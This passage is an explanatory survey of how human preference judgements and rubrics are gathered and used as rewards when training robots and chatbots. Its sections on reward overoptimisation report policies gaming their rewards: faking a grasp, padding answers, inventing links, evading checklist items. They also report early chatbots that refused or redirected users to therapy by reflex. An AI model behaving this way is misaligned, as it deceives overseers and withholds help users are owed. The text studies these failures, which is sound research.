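For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 69 paid annotators judge which clip sounded more natural in 99,000 pairs of artificial speech clips. The question resembles the ConceptNet one, but here the criterion was defined. The annotators had training and a manual, which describes natural speech as clear, free of robotic tones, well paced and correctly stressed, with intonation that is "natural and expressive". Because this definition uses the word "natural", annotators still had to decide for themselves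 what natural intonation is.

After the researchers removed ties, two annotators agreed on 69.0% of pairs. That is higher than the 59.5% for ConceptNet paths, but the items were different, so the guidelines may not be the reason. With the same guidelines, agreement was 74% for ordinary Chinese speech and 62% for ordinary English speech. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators, most of whom were native speakers of Mandarin, which suggests that written criteria don't make up for knowing a language less well.

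The researchers also narrowed the criterion after collecting the judgements. People tended to prefer whichever clip was easier to understand, which hid subtler differences in naturalness, so the researchers kept only pairs in which a speech recognition program made similar numbers of errors on both clips. This is a sensible way to deal with a feature that dominates people's choices, and someone studying legal answers could likewise keep only pairs of similar length. But the researchers also in effect decided that being easy to understand was not what they meant by natural.

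As with the ConceptNet paths, indicators chosen in advance predicted people's choices poorly. On 1,000 pairs where the annotators all agreed, the speech recogniser's error rate predicted the preferred clip 57.9% of the time. The best of six existing programs for rating audio reached 60.8%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the new judgements reached 72.7%.

The ranking of the methods changed completely when Zhang and colleagues paired recordings of two voice actors with commercial clones of their voices. They assumed that the real recording was always more natural. The Bradley-Terry model picked it 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Two fake-speech detectors picked it at least 98% of the time, although they had scored below 50% on the first set. A learned score can therefore do worse than a fixed indicator when the items are unlike its training data. However, the assumption is questionable,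 because a good clone might sound as natural as the actor.

### What rubrics do better

A rubric gives a reason for each score. If a memo gets 14 points out of 20, its writer can see which six points are missing and fix them. If the memo instead gets a Bradley-Terry score of −0.4, the writer learns only that lawyers tended to prefer other memos. A rubric can also set a fixed standard that every memo could meet.

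The reasons also make mistakes easier to find. When GPT-5.4's rubric scores came out in the wrong order, Yang and colleagues traced the problem to the deductions using scores they already had. But to find out how much the pairwise judgements depended on length, they had to write new answers and collect 300 more judgements.

Someone who appeals a rubric score can dispute a single point, and another examiner can check that point against the text. This matters most when a score affects a person's grade, job or legal rights, because that person needs to know what to challenge.

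Rubrics are also better at enforcing essential requirements that are rarely broken. Suppose one memo in 50 gives the wrong filing deadline, which could lose the client's case. If software pairs memos at random, only about 4% of comparisons will include such a memo. A lawyer asked which memo is better may not check the date, and might choose a well-argued memo with the wrong deadline over a dull memo with the right one. A rubric can require a date check for every memo, but it has to make the correct deadline a condition for passing. If the deadline is just worth two points out of 20, a memo with the wrong date can still score 18.

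Rubric scores are still subjective. An annotator who likes a memo overall may give it generous marks on every criterion. This halo effect makes the separate marks look more informative than they are. In the legal study, several lawyers who scored the same answers agreed only moderately (0.442).

Researchers can combine the two methods. They can check essential requirements first and compare only the items that pass, or start with open comparisons, find the features that predict people's choices, and write a rubric from those. It makes sense to collect the open judgements first, because annotators who have already used a rubric may keep applying it.

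| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts recognise quality but cannot list what it consists of | Open comparison | A rubric would probably leave out part of it |
| Annotators understand the criterion differently | Detailed written criteria | A short definition may not change how people judge |
| Items often share the same faults | Side-by-side comparison with written criteria | Annotators treat a shared fault more consistently |
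| Items differ conspicuously in length or tone, which should not count | Separate ratings with written criteria, or pairs matched on that feature | People and models may choose by the conspicuous feature |
| The researcher needs only a ranking and can pool many judgements | Open comparison | A slight individual preference for the better item is enough |
| Each item must meet a fixed standard | Rubric | Scores from comparisons are only relative |
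| One rare fault makes an item unusable | Pass-or-fail check, then comparison | Annotators may overlook the fault or let other strengths outweigh it |
| Somebody must explain or defend the score | Rubric | Others can check each point separately |

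## Training a model on the learned score

Ranking essays or filtering ConceptNet paths by score leaves the items unchanged. When the score is used as a reward, a model produces new items, and training changes the model so that its items score higher. This is a much harder test of the score, because the model will also produce kinds of items that no annotator has compared.

Even picking from existing items exposes errors in the score. Suppose an item's learned score is its true score plus a random error, and that true scores and errors are normally distributed, average zero and vary equally. An item with a learned score of 3 then has an expected true score of only 1.5, because items at the top usually got there partly through lucky errors. In general,

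expected true score = learned score × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula and point out that such errors only make the gains smaller than they look. A higher learned score still means a higher true score on average.

Systematic errors are worse. Adjacent-word similarity, for example, overrates ConceptNet paths through very common words such as "a" and "after". Filtering existing paths with it will let some nonsense through, but searching for the highest-scoring paths could return almost only nonsense.

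### The training loop

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, so that its behaviour earns more reward. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward comes from people's choices, and four steps repeat:

1. The policy acts, and a program records short clips of its behaviour.
2. Annotators compare pairs of clips.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to the choices collected so far.
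4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its score from the reward model, which leads to new behaviour and new clips.

People judge whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every moment. The reward model therefore scores each moment, adds up the scores over each clip, and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry rule. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits the influence of a mistaken click on an obvious pair.

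Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They made the comparisons themselves, so they never had to explain to anyone else what a good backflip looks like. Their training used no hand-coded reward, but *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) trained a robot with a hand-coded backflip reward that it credits to them. Their backflip experiment therefore shows that comparisons can replace a hand-coded reward, but not that writing one was impossible.

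For the standard robot tasks, contractors made most of the comparisons. They had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", using a guide that defined what counted as better. For one walking robot, the first priority was moving to the right and the tiebreaker was height. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than artificial choices based on the true reward, apparently because people had a written instruction to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

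People need to keep comparing the policy's outputs as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy soon behaved in ways they didn't cover. In the video game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Crowdworkers decide what "helpful" means

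*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the same loop to a chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with it, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues say they mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit.

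The researchers gave workers some guidance on what "helpful" meant, so the criterion was not entirely open, but this guidance was much looser than a rubric. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and longer instructions asked them to check facts, distrust web links, and prefer polite replies without needless chatter. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with regular workers in a group chat.

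The researchers and the crowdworkers still chose the same reply only about 63% of the time on about 320 test pairs, although Bai and colleagues suspect that these pairs were unusually hard. They had picked workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for inconsistent choices. However, the crowd was small, with roughly 20 people producing about 80% of the data early in the project.

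The chatbot improved anyway. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of performance on real tasks. To test whether newer comparisons help, they retrained the chatbot roughly weekly for about five weeks and had workers compare its latest replies. They then trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. Workers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data.

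To look for overtraining, the researchers split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores were similar at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave clearly higher ones. The policy had evidently learned to exploit weaknesses specific to that model. This check can't detect weaknesses that both reward models share.

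Workers did share at least one such weakness, as they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Some of these choices may predate the warning about links, but a worker who doesn't open a link can't tell a useful source from an invented one. The reward model made a similar mistake on a question about US presidential elections, where it scored a detailed answer with subtle errors much higher than one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The second answer was honest but not much use, so its lower score isn't entirely unreasonable, but the large gap between the scores arose for the wrong reason.

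The wording of the question caused a different problem. Workers chose the *more harmful* reply, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request. Refusing was an easy way to score well, and some early versions of the chatbot recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Asking which reply is worse produces different data from asking which is better, because it leads the conversation towards worse replies and leaves the best ones unexplored.

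### How far the score can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy continues to be optimised for an imperfect score, which they call overoptimisation. Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

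They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed two formulas:

picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero. Roughly, α is the early rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement turns into harm. Both have to be estimated from experiments. The table uses the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

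| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 147 answers gives the best result here, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The proxy score keeps rising, so a researcher who watches only that score sees steady progress. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

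Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Training in several rounds, with a new reward model each time, should help a great deal. If the total distance is split evenly over k rounds and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra β × d × log(k). With α = 0.5, β = 0.15 and d = 10, the gold score is about 1.5 with one round and 3.6 with four. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. The prediction must fail at some point, since otherwise adding rounds would raise the score without limit.

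Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are always better within the range that annotators saw, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so far outside that range. Length may also accompany quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't necessarily make it more informative.

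When the criterion is undefined, the most important limitation of this experiment is that the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real training has a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. In their setup, a person fooled by the hand would count as the gold standard. The experiment therefore measures only how badly a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes about annotators, not the mistakes annotators make themselves.

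Developers can also train a policy directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning formula fits such methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) re-examines how much overoptimisation reduces performance, and notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't find an explicit law for its effect. A researcher therefore can't use their formulas to calculate how many more judgements would make a given amount of training safe.

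### Length as a shortcut

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how policies raise their scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three sets of choices. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by users' upvotes. In RLCD, a program creates the pairs by prompting a language model for better and worse replies.

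One study grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the overall gain came from the policy moving to longer answers. The study also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models that simulate human annotators then compared each trained policy with the original model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
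|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned score | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. A policy trained using nearly 20,000 human comparisons was about as good as one that aimed for a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words).

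Singhal and colleagues accept that the simulated annotators may simply like long answers, but this doesn't explain everything. When they took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the WebGPT and RLCD answers were longer than those from length-only training, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways too. They suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

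The choices favoured longer answers only slightly, but optimisation made length the main thing the policy learned. In the study of legal memos, length accounted for perhaps two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers, so a reward model trained on such choices could even more easily learn to reward length instead of quality.

Removing the length shortcut is difficult. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Another of their changes to reward-model training reduced the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off can be avoided. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage often shortened the answers, but they were still longer than before training.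 A policy that can't gain from length can also exploit something else. For methods that train directly on choices, the 2024 study of direct alignment found that a length correction didn't cure overoptimisation and might even make it worse.

### One general principle or many specific ones

In constitutional AI, developers write the criterion as a set of principles, and a language model makes the comparisons. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how specific the principles have to be. They wanted a chatbot that doesn't take risks too readily, insist on having its own identity, or express a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication. One set of principles described these traits, with four principles for each. The other set contained only nine wordings of the question of which reply was better for humanity.

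A 175-billion-parameter model graded each pair of replies against one randomly chosen principle, giving a probability that each reply was better. The researchers fitted a reward model to these probabilities. The cleanest comparison used the same questions and replies and varied only the principles. On test questions about nine related traits, the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. The general principles did worst on insistence on self-identity, where the reward model scored the harmless reply higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

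The general principles also worked for harms they didn't mention. On 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers agreed which was less harmful, reward models based on these principles picked the less harmful reply more often than one trained on human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged a chatbot trained with the general principles to be almost as harmless as one trained with a more conventional list. Training with the general principles still used human choices for helpfulness.

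"Best for humanity" is as undefined as "natural", but here one model supplies the meaning rather than many people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the model will fill in the principle from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before release. Kundu and colleagues raise a similar concern about handing important moral questions to an opaque model. Disagreement between annotators can at least show a researcher that a word has several meanings, whereas a single grader could give very consistent answers that hide the ambiguity.

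The experiment was also less general than its principles. The researchers generated their broader set of nearly 98,000 questions from the five original traits and similar ones that a model suggested, so the questions hinted at which traits the grader should look for even when the principle didn't. The general principles were effective on these traits only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. Much smaller models learned to recognise ordinary harmfulness fairly well but struggled with most of the traits.

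### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also provide the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes this as an extension of training on problems with checkable answers. In mathematics, the reward might be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a rubric with one criterion. Adding more weighted criteria lets developers train the same way on medical advice or essays, where no single answer is correct.

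*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested a version in which each request gets its own list. A 72-billion-parameter language model was given several answers of varying quality and wrote weighted yes-or-no questions meant to expose their faults. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The same model then scored two answers on each question, using small programs for tasks such as counting letters.

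The answer with the higher weighted score became the winner of the pair, and training moved a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards the winners. The baselines used the same kind of training, but the winners were chosen differently. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models that score a whole answer. For "Four fixed qualities", the 72-billion-parameter model rated every answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. For "One overall score", it rated each answer from 0 to 100 without a checklist.

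| What picked the winners | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| One overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | **72.6** | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

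IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether answers meet explicit requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's answer beats another model's overall. (One FollowBench figure looks wrong. The paper gives 72.6 for the four fixed qualities, but the scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1.)

Only the checklists improved every result, although the gain on IFEval was 0.1 points under this strict scoring and 2.3 under a looser one. The title is still too strong, because checklists scored highest only on the three tests that resemble checklists. The Skywork reward model scored highest on the two that judge which answer is better overall, and on AlpacaEval it led by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after a correction for length. Each signal did best on tests that define quality the way it does. For the same reason, rubric scores can't be used to judge open comparisons.

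A language model wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and the reward models had learned from other data, so these results don't compare people's open choices with people's written criteria. The fairest comparison is between the checklist grades and the single overall score, since the same large model gave both. Checklists did better on all five tests, which suggests that breaking quality into specific questions helps a model grader. The tests don't show whether it would help human annotators in the same way.

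Reward models were much better than checklists at predicting which answer is preferable. On the safety questions of RewardBench, which tests such predictions, the reward model Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklists 71.4%. Yet training on Skywork's scores made the policy worse on two of the three tests of explicit requirements. A researcher therefore needs to know more than a training signal's accuracy on existing pairs before choosing it.

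Policies exploit checklists as well. In early experiments, some policies described the answer in general terms without giving it. The researchers fixed this by adding the same item to every list, with the maximum weight. The item covers whether the answer addresses the request directly and whether its style suits the context. "Suits the context" is very close to an undefined criterion, and the researchers needed it to keep policies from exploiting the specific items.

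Rubrics can also complement rewards from checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, with better results than either gave alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, which a reward for the correct final answer would miss. This is good evidence for combining two kinds of explicit reward, but it doesn't show what human choices made without a stated criterion would add.

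### Finding criteria during training

A rubric's writer can't foresee every way a policy will earn points. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so the score doesn't discourage the policy from including irrelevant facts.

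OnlineRubrics compares pairs of candidate answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. In this case it might add a deduction for irrelevant detail. This is sensible because comparing answers is a good way to find what a list of criteria left out, and written criteria are easy to inspect. But someone, or some model, still has to decide whether each difference matters. If the comparisons favour confident answers, the method could add that bias to the rubric, although a person could then read it and delete it.

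Choices can also set the weights of criteria that people have already named. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this with 80 evaluators who had rated answers on separate qualities and chosen between them. Suppose the qualities are accuracy and brevity, with weights a and b that add up to 1. An evaluator picks an answer that is two points more accurate and one point less brief than the alternative, so 2a must exceed b, and a must be more than 1/3. In a second pair, the evaluator rejects an answer that is one point more accurate and one point less brief, so a must be less than 1/2. Any value of a between 1/3 and 1/2 fits both choices.

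Now suppose the same person picks an answer that is one point more accurate and two points less brief. This requires a to be more than 2/3, so no weights fit all three choices. The evaluator may have made a mistake, may care about something that isn't on the list, or may not be adding up qualities at all. Detecting such conflicts is useful because they show where the open choices don't match the stated criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* finds that weights inferred this way need a separate check against people's verdicts. The paper compares the two signals from the same people, but to evaluate answers, not to train a policy.

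### Does optimising the score serve people's values?

Christiano and colleagues hoped that their method would eventually let powerful systems serve "complex human values" instead of simple goals. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People have values that they cannot fully state.
2. Their choices reveal those values.
3. A score fitted to the choices represents the values.
4. Training a model to raise the score serves the values.

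People can have values they can't state, but someone who can't explain a choice may also have no settled view. In the speech experiments, a few words of context changed which sentences listeners found natural. If a person's answer depends this much on the wording, the question may have helped create the preference it was meant to measure. Repeating the question in other words and on other days would help distinguish a stable value from a passing impression. A value can also be easy to state once someone tries, as the hand-coded backflip reward suggests.

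Choices are reliable evidence of values only if people understand what they are choosing. The annotators who were fooled by the robot hand wanted the robot to grasp the ball, and the workers who preferred dead links presumably wanted real sources. Researchers can't separate values from mistakes in these cases by collecting more data of the same kind. The lawyers' preference for longer memos, for example, could have been either. Gao and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on this problem, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A researcher has to bring in outside assumptions about which choices are mistakes, for example that nobody wants an invented source, and each assumption partly defines the criterion.

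It matters whose values a single score represents. When annotators disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's inputs, fitting the score combines their views by Borda count, a voting rule that nobody chose. In the chatbot project, about 20 prolific workers decided most of what "helpful" meant, and they often disagreed with the researchers. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model for helpfulness predicted the workers' choices with about the right confidence on ordinary replies. That makes it a good model of those workers, but it doesn't make it a model of human values.

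The claim that researchers have tested most is that raising the score serves the values, and it is true only up to a point. Moderate training produced chatbots that people preferred and robots that did what their trainers wanted. Further training raised the score, but the measure used in place of human judgement fell. The score does not show when this decline begins, so developers have to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest outputs and be prepared to stop training.

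New human judgements are essential for correcting a reward model that wrongly predicts what annotators would say about unfamiliar outputs, but they can't correct annotators' own mistakes or settle questions on which people have no stable view. For example, if annotators never open the links in a response, another round of training may produce a policy that is better at inventing convincing links.
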